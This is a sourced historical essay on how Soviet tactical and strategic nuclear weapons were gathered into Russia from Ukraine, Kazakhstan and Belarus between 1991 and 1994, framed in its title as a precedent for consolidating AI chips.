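# The consolidation of Soviet nuclear weapons into Russia after 1991, and what it suggests for consolidating AI chips

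## The Soviet arsenal in 1991 and the decision to gather it in Russia

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, its nuclear weapons were in four newly independent states: Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. By November 1996 every warhead in the other three republics had gone to Russia, which became the only nuclear-armed successor of the Soviet state. The army removed the short-range weapons within months, but the long-range ones took years, largely because Ukraine wanted payment, aid and promises about its security in return. According to *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn 2022), South Africa is the only other state that has had nuclear weapons and given them up. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would gather the most powerful AI chips into monitored facilities, which would also require persuading states to give up something they consider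 strategic.

### The weapons and where they stood

A nuclear weapon's warhead, the part that explodes, can be moved separately from its delivery vehicle, the missile or aircraft that carries it to the target. A republic could therefore send its warheads away and still have missiles in their silos. Ukraine was in this position at the end of 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons in Russia*.

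Strategic weapons can strike another continent. They are the warheads carried by intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers. Tactical weapons are for use on or near a battlefield, and *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* (Woolf, 2006) lists mines, artillery shells, missiles and bombs among them. *Warheads and Soviet Chaos*, an article in The National Interest, explains that Soviet strategic missiles always stood ready with their warheads mounted. Most tactical warheads, by contrast, were stored in depots apart from their launchers. Because the tactical weapons were small, numerous and already in storage, they were easier to collect, but their theft was also a greater worry.

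Many warheads contained highly enriched uranium (HEU), which was about 90 per cent uranium-235. HEU can be diluted to low-enriched uranium (LEU), which is about 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235 and fuels nuclear power stations, so the warheads had commercial as well as military value.

Two treaties set the legal terms. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia in place of the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) and requires every other member to forgo nuclear weapons. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 31 July 1991, provided for them to cut their strategic arms by up to 40 per cent. It limited missiles, bombers and launchers, which inspectors can count, and attributed a number of warheads to each.

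The most detailed public inventory is *The Soviet Nuclear Archipelago* by Robert Norris, an analyst at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation that also tracked nuclear arsenals. Norris estimated that there were 27,000 operational weapons in January 1992, about 12,000 of them strategic and 15,000 tactical. The table compares his figures with those of Budjeryn, the Congressional Research Service and two further sources. The National Intelligence Council's *Impact of Republic Sovereignty on Soviet Strategic Forces* (1991), a declassified American memorandum, lists weapons base by base. De Andreis and Calogero's *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (1995) reproduces the numbers that the Soviet government declared for START I.

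| Republic | Long-range missiles | Heavy bombers | Strategic warheads, START I count (September 1990) | Strategic warheads, other estimates | Tactical weapons, estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,067 on land (SS-18, SS-19, SS-24, SS-25 and older types); 892 on submarines | 22 | 7,327 | about 8,750 | about 12,000 |
| Ukraine | 130 SS-19 (6 warheads each); 46 SS-24 (10 each) | 33 to 44 | 1,568 | 1,570 to over 1,900 | 2,275 to 2,600 |
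| Kazakhstan | 104 SS-18 (10 each) | 40 | 1,360 | about 1,230 to 1,410 | none left by January 1992 |
| Belarus | 72 to 81 SS-25 (1 each) | none | 54 | 72 to 81 | from just over 100 to 725 |

Even by the low figures, Ukraine had the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world on its soil, and Kazakhstan the fourth. Each had more warheads than Britain, France and China combined.

### Why the counts differ

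Most of the disagreement over strategic warheads is about bombers. Each missile carries a known number of warheads, and the sources hardly differ on the 1,240 carried by Ukraine's 176 missiles. A bomber can carry many cruise missiles or few, so any count depends on an assumed load. Kazakhstan's forty Bear bombers are the clearest example. The START figure of 1,360 warheads for Kazakhstan includes 1,040 on missiles, which leaves 320 for the bombers, or eight each. The National Intelligence Council assumed six each, for a total of 240. De Andreis and Calogero estimate that the bombers had 370 cruise missiles.

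The same arithmetic explains why counts of Ukraine's strategic warheads range from 1,568 to about 1,900, since they differ mainly in the bomber loads they assume. The START count of 1,568 includes only 328 for bombers. De Andreis and Calogero calculated bomber loads by aircraft type and got 494, which brings the country's total to roughly 1,730. Budjeryn puts the cruise missiles at about 600, for a total near 1,840, and warns that published figures for them run from 588 to more than 1,000. A collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington, gives a total of over 1,900. The gap of about 300 between the treaty number and the higher ones is therefore not evidence that warheads went missing.

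The counts also depend on the date. The September 1990 declaration listed 54 SS-25 missiles in Belarus, and the Soviet army deployed 27 more there after the signing of START I, bringing the total to 81. Six additional Blackjack bombers arrived in Ukraine in the second half of 1991, during the last months of the Soviet Union.

The total also depends on which aircraft count as strategic. The National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016) takes its total from the intelligence memorandum, which included medium bombers, aircraft with a shorter range than the heavy bombers of START I. Without them, the total is about 2,870. The choice greatly affects the count for Belarus, which had some 300 weapons for medium bombers and 72 on missiles.

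Counts of tactical weapons are the least reliable part of every inventory, because START I did not cover these weapons and Soviet officials never published numbers. Norris puts the number in Belarus at 725 and Budjeryn at "more than 100", a gap so wide that neither figure deserves much trust. The estimates for Ukraine are closer together, but this doesn't confirm them, since they come from outsiders relying on much the same limited evidence.

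Even within Norris's figures for Russia, the missiles and bombers he describes carry about 7,500 warheads, some 1,250 fewer than the strategic total in his table. The figure of 27,000 covered only operational weapons. Norris thought the true number could be 30,000 or more if it included warheads that the army had withdrawn but not yet dismantled, and the intelligence memorandum also gave about 30,000. In December 1991 the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, gave a range of 25,000 to 30,000 on television and said that even if Moscow kept control of 99 per cent of its weapons, it could lose control of as many as 250.

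### Who held the weapons, and who could fire them

The 12th Main Directorate, a branch of the Soviet defence ministry, stored and guarded warheads and moved them between factories, depots and bases. Its troops were separate from the units that would have fired the weapons, so two organisations had to cooperate to ready a tactical weapon. Each warhead had a serial number, and the directorate's chief engineer said in December 1991 that inspectors could follow a warhead from production to dismantlement. According to the National Intelligence Council, about a third of all warheads were on deployed missiles. The rest were in storage, either at sites that served nearby forces or at 28 large national depots. All 28 depots were in the four republics that also had strategic weapons.

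Authority to launch followed a different chain of command, which ended in Moscow. De Andreis and Calogero describe a system in which the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had a briefcase with codes. One electronic device checked and combined the president's and defence minister's codes, another added those of the chief of the General Staff, and the resulting permission went to the commanders of the strategic forces. Missile crews then needed a further set of codes, which they did not hold, to unlock the missiles.

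The arrangement was meant to keep any one person from having complete control. It may have broken down during the failed coup of August 1991, when the chief of the General Staff possibly had access to all three nuclear briefcases for a day or two.

Moscow had operational control throughout, meaning it could order and carry out a launch. Administrative control is authority over the troops around the weapons and over their pay, bases and supplies, and it could pass to a republic without the transfer of any codes. In April 1993 Ukraine took the missile troops on its territory into its own armed forces and paid them. Many, though not all, swore allegiance to Kyiv. They could not launch missiles on Ukrainian orders without defeating the blocking devices and finding new targeting data. But with soldiers at the silos, Ukraine could obstruct a launch, and De Andreis and Calogero mention the crude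 method of parking a truck on a silo's roof. Ukraine could also keep inspectors and removal crews out, and its bargaining position rested more on that than on any threat to fire.

### Why Washington and Moscow wanted one successor

The Soviet Union broke up in about four months. After the August coup, power moved from the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, to Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. Ukrainians voted for independence on 1 December. A week later Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared the Soviet Union at an end and founded the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a loose association which eight more republics joined at Almaty on 21 December. It was unclear who commanded the weapons in those weeks. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Weapon Bases in the Soviet Union* reported a defence ministry spokesman as saying that the military did, under a State Council made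 up of Gorbachev, the leaders of the twelve remaining republics and several ministers and advisers. On 25 December Gorbachev handed Yeltsin the briefcase with the launch codes (Lunev 1995, *Do the Russians Know Where Their Nuclear Weapons Are*).

James Baker, the secretary of state, had already said at Princeton on 12 December that the United States did not want new nuclear states and opposed any additional independent command over nuclear weapons. He said republics that sought full independence should join the NPT without nuclear arms and accept international inspection. Washington and its allies made diplomatic recognition conditional on a pledge of this kind.

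American officials wanted the weapons gathered in Russia because they worried about the NPT. One of the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers had just ceased to exist, and in 1995 its members were to decide whether to extend it indefinitely. Three new nuclear states, or even one, would have weakened the case for extension. Baker also feared a war among the successor states, a "Yugoslavia with nukes", though his own department's intelligence bureau considered war between Russia and Ukraine highly unlikely. Fear of an attack on the United States had little influence. The missiles in Ukraine and Kazakhstan had American targets, but Budjeryn finds that nobody in Washington seriously thought the new governments were a danger to the country.

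Safe custody was another argument for consolidation, since fewer and better-guarded sites are easier to watch, but it did not by itself favor Russia. Budjeryn notes that concern about lax controls extended to Russia as well as the three republics. The intelligence memorandum of September 1991 warned that large or unplanned shipments by road and rail would expose warheads to seizure or sabotage, and it judged the existing protection generally adequate unless the country fell into civil war. Leaving many weapons in place under Russian guard would have been defensible if safe custody had been the only consideration, but they had to be moved to limit the number of states with a claim to nuclear status.

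Yeltsin called for the transfer of all the weapons to Russia as early as August 1991. Russia was claiming the Soviet seat on the United Nations Security Council and the Soviet place under the NPT, and neither claim met resistance. A monopoly on the arsenal suited its position as the only great power among the successor states. Russia and the United States therefore jointly pressed the three republics. The National Security Archive observes that gathering the weapons in Russia directly served Russian security, and that later Russian commentary dismissing the process as disarmament forced on Moscow by America leaves this out.

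### The roads not taken

The policy had doubters in both Washington and Moscow. Cheney and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, at first welcomed the spread of the weapons beyond Russia, because it would break up the old Soviet strategic complex and strengthen the new states against Moscow. Their position meant accepting several nuclear states, or at least not hurrying to prevent them, but the State Department's concern for the NPT prevailed. Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the last Soviet defence minister, wanted to preserve a single military space across the former union, where the weapons could stay in place as long as Moscow controlled them. Some Russian commentators would have let the republics keep the arms if they shared the cost of maintaining them and later dismantled them themselves.

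Destroying the weapons in place would have been difficult, though it would have spared the three republics from handing them to a neighbour that some of their politicians distrusted. Robert Gates, the director of the CIA, reported that the Soviet dismantling plants were few and all in Russia. The plants were taking apart roughly 1,500 warheads a year. By Norris's figures, about 6,250 weapons lay in the three republics, which would have taken more than four years to dismantle at that rate, even if Russia had left its own warheads until last. Building new plants in Ukraine or Kazakhstan would have taken time and money, and would have taught their staff how warheads are built.

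Yeltsin raised an easier option with Baker in January 1992. Russian technicians might disable the missiles outside Russia by swapping a minor component in each during routine maintenance, according to a cable that the National Security Archive published. This would have removed the military danger but would not have solved the legal problem.

Joint control got further than the other options. In November 1991 Kazakhstan's leader, Nursultan Nazarbaev, proposed a dual-key arrangement for the Soviet arsenal. Baker's Princeton speech allowed for such an arrangement, saying that a single authority could be based on collective decisions and that the republics should work out its form. At Almaty in December, the CIS members promised a joint command of strategic forces and single control over nuclear weapons. Under the terms agreed that month, the Russian president would decide on nuclear use in agreement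 with the leaders of Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, and in consultation with the other members.

Formally, this gave the leaders of Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus a veto. Technicians installed a special communications network linking the presidential offices in Kyiv, Almaty and Minsk with Yeltsin's. But the three leaders asked for a key to the weapons on their territory and did not get one. De Andreis and Calogero suspect that consultation would have worked as it does in NATO, "time and circumstances permitting". A president who objected could have telephoned Yeltsin but would have had no technical means to stop him from using the weapons.

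### Why the joint command lapsed

The joint command needed a common army, but the members disagreed about having one. Russia, Belarus, Armenia and the Central Asian states favoured a single force, while Ukraine, Moldova, Azerbaijan and Georgia began building national armies from the Soviet units on their soil. Belarus was short of money for the large military it had inherited, so it turned directly to Russia and in July 1992 placed the missile divisions on its territory under Russian jurisdiction.

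For a time Shaposhnikov, now commander of the CIS forces, had one of the three briefcases, and the commander of a new CIS strategic force had another. Both men were Russian officers, and it was unclear whether they answered to the president of Russia or to the council of CIS heads of state. In peacetime this ambiguity was tolerable, even useful, because Ukraine could describe the weapons as under common control while Moscow kept the codes.

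Ukraine's takeover of the missile troops in the spring of 1993 forced a decision on the joint command, which ended on 15 June. Russia's partners had approved draft agreements that left the right to control nuclear weapons with the CIS command. Pavel Grachev, the Russian defence minister, rejected them, arguing that the CIS was not a state and so could have no right to control or use such weapons. His legal point was fair, though Russia had tolerated the arrangement for eighteen months. Moscow then restored the Soviet structure, with one set of codes each for the Russian president, defence minister and chief of the General Staff.

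## How the tactical weapons were moved to Russia by May 1992

De Andreis and Calogero count some 3,000 tactical warheads that the Soviet army brought home from Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany between 1989 and August 1991, before the union broke up. Roughly 2,100 were for ground forces and 900 for aircraft. The military therefore had recent practice when it began emptying the depots in Ukraine and Belarus.

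### Clearing the outer republics

Within the Soviet Union, the army withdrew tactical weapons from the Caucasus first. Handler (1999), in *Russian Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Rates and Storage Site Capacity*, collected Russian generals' later accounts of when and why this happened. One recalled that the military feared another earthquake like the one in Armenia in December 1988. Another said it had advance warning of ethnic violence. Viktor Samsonov, a former chief of the Transcaucasus military district, said that every nuclear weapon had left Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan before the summer of 1990.

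American newspapers reported that armed separatists had attacked a nuclear depot near Baku during the riots of January 1990 and had almost captured a weapon. Handler isn't convinced, because the attackers may have targeted another military site and the army may already have emptied the depot. Officials in Moscow denied throughout 1990 that they were moving warheads out of troubled republics, so the dates of the moves depend on what officers said afterwards.

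The Baltic states probably came next. De Andreis and Calogero think the army cleared them right after the failed coup of August 1991, when those states became independent. The last weapons left Central Asia by the end of 1991, though the latest date Handler cites for Kazakhstan is the end of January 1992. General Sergei Zelentsov of the 12th Main Directorate, who ran the transfers, said his troops started with the republics farthest from Russia and worked inwards.

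The new governments did not always know the condition of the weapons on their soil. In February 1992 the president of Turkmenistan told James Baker that his country had three sets of Soviet tactical nuclear weapons. Baker already knew about them, and American intelligence had learned that Moscow had disarmed them without telling the Turkmens.

### The presidential initiatives of autumn 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. Bush presented these as unilateral steps, but he asked Gorbachev to match them. De Andreis and Calogero interpret the offer as a response to the Soviet collapse, since by their count ten of the fifteen republics still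 had tactical weapons.

Gorbachev answered on 5 October. He promised to destroy the Soviet army's nuclear artillery shells, mines and short-range missile warheads, and to take tactical weapons off ships, submarines and naval aircraft. He also promised to move warheads for anti-aircraft missiles to central bases. If the United States did the same, he would also put the bombs and missiles of front-line aircraft into central storage.

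The CIA's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges*, a secret memorandum from November 1991, estimated that the Soviet Union had between 7,500 and 15,000 tactical warheads at 146 sites, almost 60 per cent of them in Russia. The agency expected Gorbachev's unconditional promises to lead to the destruction of 4,000 to 9,000 warheads and to put another 1,300 to 2,800 naval ones into central storage. It estimated that his offer on aircraft weapons covered 2,000 to 3,500 more. These wide ranges show how little Washington knew about the stockpile.

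The CIA doubted that Gorbachev had acted mainly for military reasons. Soviet negotiators had earlier refused to scrap all their artillery shells and short-range missile warheads because they hoped to trade them for cuts in Western aircraft. The agency thought the Soviets gave up this leverage partly because these were the most accessible warheads in the non-Russian republics. Another reason for worry was that, according to a Russian source cited by De Andreis and Calogero, some old tactical warheads had unreliable mechanical blocking devices and others had none.

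Because the pledges were not a treaty, no parliament had to vote on them and neither side had to admit inspectors, so work could start at once. But the pledges did not settle where the weapons would go. The CIA could not tell whether "central storage" meant large depots anywhere in the Soviet Union or only those in Russia, and it was unsure that the depots had enough room. It expected eliminating the warheads to take at least several years.

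### The Alma-Ata deadline

The republics' leaders reached an agreement on nuclear weapons at Alma-Ata (now Almaty) on 21 December 1991. Article 6 required Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to ensure that all tactical weapons were moved to "central factory premises" by 1 July 1992, for dismantling under joint supervision. It did not specify who would supervise or how.

Ukraine had only recently accepted the transfer. *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994* (Skootsky, 1995) records that in September 1991 Leonid Kravchuk, who became president that December, opposed moving nuclear weapons from one republic to another. At the end of October his foreign minister, Anatoliy Zlenko, said that Ukraine wanted the weapons both moved and destroyed, with full guarantees that nobody would use them in the meantime. The Alma-Ata agreement met this demand on paper by promising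 joint supervision.

Nine days later, at Minsk, the CIS members went further and agreed that Ukraine's tactical weapons would be dismantled, not just removed, by 1 July 1992. Russia could meet the deadline for removing them but had little chance of meeting the one for dismantling them. Kravchuk put the number of tactical weapons in Ukraine at 2,200. The CIA estimated that the Russian plants could dismantle about 1,500 warheads a year, so Ukraine's alone would have taken almost eighteen months, and the plants had thousands of others to dismantle.

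### From bunker to depot

Shipments under the agreement started in January 1992, although Zelentsov said weapons had been leaving Ukraine and Belarus since late 1991. The shipments included aircraft bombs, artillery shells, mines, anti-aircraft warheads and, from Ukraine, naval torpedoes and cruise missile warheads.

The crews first disabled each warhead so that it could not produce a nuclear explosion. De Andreis and Calogero say this meant removing the arming, fusing and firing mechanisms. These parts are outside the warhead's casing, so technicians could remove them where the weapon was kept, without taking it apart.

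The warheads were then loaded onto trains and trucks. According to an account by Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, quoted by De Andreis and Calogero, no rail car carried more than two warheads and no truck more than one. An armoured personnel carrier drove between each truck and the next, and aircraft covered the convoy. The authorities closed public roads whenever more than three warheads were travelling. Troops of the 12th Main Directorate were responsible for security along the way.

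In February 1992, American and CIS defence officials were also planning for the United States to supply special boxcars and bulletproof blankets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Bury Soviet Nuclear Arms Prepared* (1992).

De Andreis and Calogero estimate that the army moved some 6,000 warheads in total in under six months, which would take at least 3,000 carloads at two warheads per car. They quote two Russian analysts, Alexei Arbatov and Yuri Pinchukov, who assumed an average of 50 warheads per train, or 25 loaded cars. On that assumption, the army ran about 120 trains, or four to five a week.

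The figure of 6,000 may be too high for the first months of 1992. By Norris's estimates, only about 3,000 tactical weapons were still outside Russia in January, which would halve the number of trains to about 60. Russian specialists spoke in February of withdrawing about 6,500, so the larger numbers may include weapons that left the republics in late 1991. Running even that many trains in four months would have been demanding, and De Andreis and Calogero know of no serious accident.

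Arbatov and Pinchukov estimated the rail traffic for the next stage, from the depots to the dismantlement plants. If Russia sent 3,000 to 4,000 warheads a year, it would need 60 to 80 trains, each travelling for three to five days. They concluded that one or two of these trains would be moving on any given day. Their figures give an average of between a half and just over one, so this is a little high unless they also counted the empty trains going back. They considered transport possibly the weakest link, because accidents on Russian railways were becoming more frequent.

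The depots receiving the trains had not been built for so many weapons. Zelentsov reportedly said that spring, "There isn't a single storage facility that hasn't been filled to capacity." Handler estimates that a large national depot has six to eight bunkers and holds 240 to 400 warheads. Six thousand warheads would fill 15 to 25 of these depots, and he estimates that Russia had the equivalent of about 20. Russia also had smaller sites, but its own units were handing in their tactical weapons at the same time, as Gorbachev had promised.

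Two later estimates by Russian analysts put the depots in the rear at between 118 and 220 per cent of their capacity. The army stored some of the overflow in depots meant for conventional ammunition. In late 1996 a senior officer of the 12th Main Directorate told members of the Russian parliament that the depots were still too full, because the plants were behind schedule in dismantling weapons. The CIA had been right that elimination would be slow, even though moving the weapons took only months.

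### Ukraine halts the transfer

Kravchuk announced on 24 January 1992 that 35 per cent of the tactical weapons in Ukraine had been removed, and on 6 February that half had. On 12 March he announced that he had suspended the transfer, saying Ukraine had no adequate assurance that Russia was destroying the weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine Switches Signals Again on Nuclear Weapons* reported the complaint in stronger terms, as a claim that Russia was not dismantling them.

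He had some grounds for this. Mitchell Reiss, an American scholar whose 1995 history Handler draws on, attributes the delay to a backlog at the Russian plants. Belarus had similar worries but didn't stop its shipments. Its acting defence minister, Petr Chaus, said on 14 March that his government had little information about where the weapons were going or how Russia would destroy them.

It is less clear what Kravchuk stopped. Zelentsov dated the suspension to 23 February, more than two weeks before the announcement. According to Reiss, the Russian military had scheduled a break of a few weeks starting that day. If so, the trains had already paused on Russia's schedule, and Kravchuk was trying to keep them from starting again.

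Kravchuk came under pressure at once. A week after the announcement, reports from Moscow claimed that he had backed down in a telephone call with Yeltsin. A senior official in Kyiv denied it, but NATO said the Ukrainian foreign ministry had assured it that the transfer would finish by July as planned. Hiatt (1992) reported in The Washington Post that a senior general in Moscow saw almost no chance of meeting that deadline. De Andreis and Calogero give Baker most of the credit for Kravchuk's eventual change of course. Russia and Ukraine were also quarrelling over the Black Sea Fleet, which made it harder for Kravchuk to give way to Yeltsin in public.

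On 9 April the Rada, Ukraine's parliament, repeated that the country would not have nuclear weapons, but claimed a right to control the non-use of those on its territory. A week later Kravchuk and Yeltsin signed a new agreement on moving the weapons to Russia, with a protocol on how the two sides would monitor their destruction. The deadline for the move was still 1 July. Kravchuk told a high-level American delegation in Kyiv about the agreement, and the Russian foreign minister telephoned Baker to confirm that Yeltsin had signed too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia, Ukraine Sign Accord on Nuclear Arms Destruction*.

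The last weapons left Ukraine less than three weeks later, on the night of 5 May. Reiss explains this speed by claiming that Russia ignored the suspension and resumed shipments in late March, as it had always planned, and that the Ukrainian military had only a rudimentary ability to detect the shipments.

The published numbers make Reiss's claim plausible. Between Kravchuk's two announcements, the crews removed about 15 per cent of 2,200 weapons in 13 days, or about 25 a day. A Russian general said the final phase involved about 1,000 weapons. At 25 a day, these would have taken 40 days, about the time from late March to 5 May. But the numbers don't prove that Reiss is right, because the crews could have worked twice as fast after the April agreement, as they may have done in early January.

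Kravchuk was in Washington when the transfer ended. On 6 May he reaffirmed that Ukraine would send its remaining short-range weapons to Russia by 1 July, while Zelentsov told reporters in Moscow that all of them had already arrived. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported both statements. Headlines that JPRS (1992), an American government translation service, collected that month show the confusion that followed. On 6 May an official on Russian television could not confirm the withdrawal, and by 8 May Ukraine and the CIS command were blaming each other. A Moscow newspaper concluded that Kravchuk had not known everything.

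Belarus had finished slightly earlier, in late April, according to its own officials, but the CIA still thought on 6 May that 50 to 100 weapons remained there.

### General Skipalskiy's account

Oleksandr Skipalskiy, who headed Ukrainian military intelligence in the 1990s, gave a different account of the suspension more than thirty years later. He told RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, that he had ordered a review of the transfer and that the resulting report recommended cancelling it. He remembers watching Yevhen Marchuk, the head of the security service, put the report in a folder to take to the president. The removals then stopped for two weeks and started again without explanation.

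Skipalskiy believes that Moscow was determined to remove the tactical weapons because they were the easiest for Ukraine to keep. In his view, Russian officials frightened Washington with talk of nuclear terrorism, and the Americans then "helped to twist Ukraine's arm". He also recalls that civilian officials near a large depot in the Ivano-Frankivsk region objected to the removal, and that there was a similar dispute at Sambir, in western Ukraine.

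This is one man's memory, recorded after Russia had invaded his country, and RFE/RL does not reproduce the report. The interview's range of 2,800 to 4,200 tactical weapons is well above Kravchuk's 2,200 and mostly above the 3,000 or so given in FAS's *Ukraine Special Weapons*. Skipalskiy says he doesn't know who advised Kravchuk or what arguments decided the matter. His account is therefore good evidence that the report existed, which he says he commissioned and saw, but weak evidence that it caused the suspension. Kravchuk's public reason was dismantlement, and he could have had both that and the report in mind.

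A pause of two weeks is about right if the shipments stopped around 12 March and resumed in late March, as Reiss claims, but far too short if they resumed only after the agreement of 16 April. Skipalskiy also says that Ukraine had asked to follow every step, and that the Russians showed its observers a building but let nobody inside to see whether warheads were being destroyed.

### Why it went so quickly

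The weapons could be moved by May 1992 mainly because the 12th Main Directorate already had them. Moscow's own troops stored and guarded the warheads and loaded them onto Moscow's trains, so no republic had to hand anything over. Skipalskiy says that some units in Ukraine still took orders from Moscow in the first months of independence, and that when an officer told his men their leadership had agreed to the removal, they obeyed.

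The directorate also had a procedure already, because its troops moved warheads back and forth for maintenance. Handler thinks the first shipments of January 1992 were probably a continuation of this traffic. Most tactical warheads were already in storage, so the army did not have to take them off missiles or close launch sites first.

The transfer also went faster because START I did not cover tactical weapons, so nobody had to agree on counting rules or wait for ratification. The presidents' pledges and the Alma-Ata agreement were enough. The strategic weapons were tied to START I, which needed approval from five parliaments and did not enter into force until December 1994.

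The republics also asked for very little in return. Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons without a public dispute. Ukraine objected only after half of its weapons had left, and then asked for proof of dismantlement, not money or protection. Washington and Moscow wanted the same outcome, so Kravchuk had no powerful government to support him.

These conditions made the transfer fast but hard for anyone outside the Russian military to follow. The agreements called for joint supervision, yet Ukraine's president apparently did not know that the transfer was finished.

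### What Ukraine gave up by moving first

Ukraine sent more than 2,000 tactical warheads to Russia without agreeing on a price. Its prime minister, Leonid Kuchma, complained in the autumn of 1992 that it had received nothing for them, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Late in 1993, a year and a half after the warheads had reached Russia, Ukraine was still seeking compensation for the uranium inside them.

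Ukraine also received no security promise in exchange. On 6 May, with the last weapons already in Russia, Bush declared that Ukraine's future security was important to the United States, but he committed to nothing. Ukraine also didn't get reliable evidence that Russia had dismantled the weapons, the one thing it had openly demanded.

How much more Ukraine could have got is debatable. If Russia did resume the shipments against Kravchuk's orders, he had little physical control over the depots, and a threat to keep the weapons would have been partly a bluff. Ukraine did not take over the missile troops on its territory until 1993. At the time of the shipments, it had also been independent for only a few months and needed good relations with the West.

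Ukraine had leverage in December 1991, when Russia and the United States wanted it to agree to a deadline. That was the time to demand something in exchange, or at least to make each shipment of warheads conditional on proof that Russia had dismantled the previous one. Some Ukrainian politicians said so then. Serhiy Holovaty, a member of the Rada's foreign affairs commission, said in January 1992 that Ukraine would not give up its nuclear weapons "without something in return". Trains were already taking the tactical warheads to Russia by that point, and his argument had more effect on what happened to the strategic warheads, which were still in Ukraine.

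## How the strategic weapons were negotiated away, from Lisbon to the Trilateral Statement

START I covered the strategic weapons, but neither side had ratified it when the Soviet Union, one of its two signatories, dissolved. Some government had to take over the Soviet obligations to admit American inspectors to the bases and destroy missiles and silos on schedule. Many of these bases were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

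The United States at first wanted to leave the three republics out of START I. In January 1992 Reginald Bartholomew, an American under-secretary of state, toured the four capitals with a proposal that only Russia's parliament should ratify the treaty, and that the other three should make separate agreements with Russia about carrying it out. Budjeryn, who worked in the archives of several of the governments, found that all three objected because they considered themselves successors of the Soviet Union as much as Russia was. Even Belarus objected, though it cooperated on every other nuclear question. Andrei Kozyrev, the Russian foreign minister, replied in April that the treaty dealt only with nuclear arsenals, so a country that had promised to be nuclear-free should not join it.

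But the republics could keep inspectors out of the missile bases, and an American defence department lawyer had warned in October 1990 that a Soviet break-up would endanger verification of START I. Admitting the republics to the treaty was also risky, because equal membership alongside nuclear powers could seem to recognise them as nuclear powers too. The State Department's solution was a single protocol that admitted them to START I and committed them to the NPT.

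### The Lisbon Protocol

The foreign ministers of the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus signed the protocol in Lisbon on 23 May 1992. Article I made the four former Soviet republics successors of the Soviet Union for the purposes of START I. Article V obliged Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to join the NPT as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time" but set no date.

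START I required only reductions, so a republic could have complied with it and still kept some missiles. The United States therefore insisted that the leaders of the three republics also write letters promising to eliminate all the nuclear weapons on their territory within the seven years START I allowed. *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994* quotes the letters. Kravchuk's repeated the Rada's claim to control the non-use of the weapons in Ukraine. Stanislav Shushkevich, the chairman of Belarus's parliament, made his promise conditional on Russia being ready to receive the weapons.

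The seven years gave Ukraine more time than it had accepted at Minsk in December 1991, when it agreed to give up its strategic weapons by the end of 1994. In April 1992 Ukrainian specialists told Kravchuk that Ukraine could not safely meet that earlier deadline. The seven years would also begin only when START I entered into force, so a republic could postpone its own deadline by delaying ratification.

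The protocol did not settle who owned the weapons in the meantime. Kozyrev attached a statement that Russia considered the three republics non-nuclear from the moment of signing. Ukraine claimed in a note that it had a legitimate right to nuclear weapons, which it was giving up voluntarily. Both governments could sign because the text avoided the question. Ownership still mattered in practice, because an owner could ask for payment and have a say in where the warheads were dismantled.

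### How one parliament could block the treaty

START I could enter into force only when all five states had ratified it and exchanged their ratification documents. The US Senate declared, when it approved the treaty, that the three leaders' letters had the same force as the treaty. Russia's parliament went further and ruled out any exchange of documents until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had all joined the NPT. Each of the three therefore had to approve two treaties, and if any of them failed to, START I would not take effect for anyone.

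START II, which Bush and Yeltsin signed on 3 January 1993, was also affected, because it could not enter into force before START I. It would have limited each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 strategic warheads. Yuri Dubinin, who led the Russian delegation in the talks with Ukraine, calls it a hostage to the ratification of the earlier treaty in *Ukraine's Nuclear Ambitions* (2018). His memoir is the most detailed Russian account of the talks, and the table combines its dates with those of Budjeryn and the *Chronology*.

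| State | Approval of START I | Approval of the NPT | Entry into the NPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 2 July 1992 | 13 December 1993, one vote against | February 1994 |
| United States | 1 October 1992, 93 to 6 | already a member | already a member |
| Russia | 4 November 1992, 157 to 1, with 26 abstentions | in the Soviet Union's place | in the Soviet Union's place |
| Belarus | 4 February 1993, 218 to 1 | 4 February 1993 | July 1993 |
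| Ukraine | 18 November 1993, with conditions | 16 November 1994, with reservations | 5 December 1994 |

Russia set its condition to stop the republics from using START I to claim nuclear status. But the condition also gave Ukraine more bargaining power, because the Rada could now delay two treaties that Washington and Moscow both wanted. START I entered into force on 5 December 1994, more than two years after Russia's parliament had approved it. For almost ten months of that time, Ukraine was the only state that had not met the condition.

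### Belarus and Kazakhstan

Belarus wanted to get rid of its weapons. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 had contaminated about a fifth of its territory, and in 1990 its parliament had declared the aim of becoming a nuclear-free zone. Belarus had only 81 missiles, all on mobile launchers, and had agreed with Russia in July 1992 that they would be removed within two years. Shushkevich, a nuclear physicist, told the deputies in February 1993 that their debate was in a sense "a farce", because Belarus had nothing to do with the weapons.

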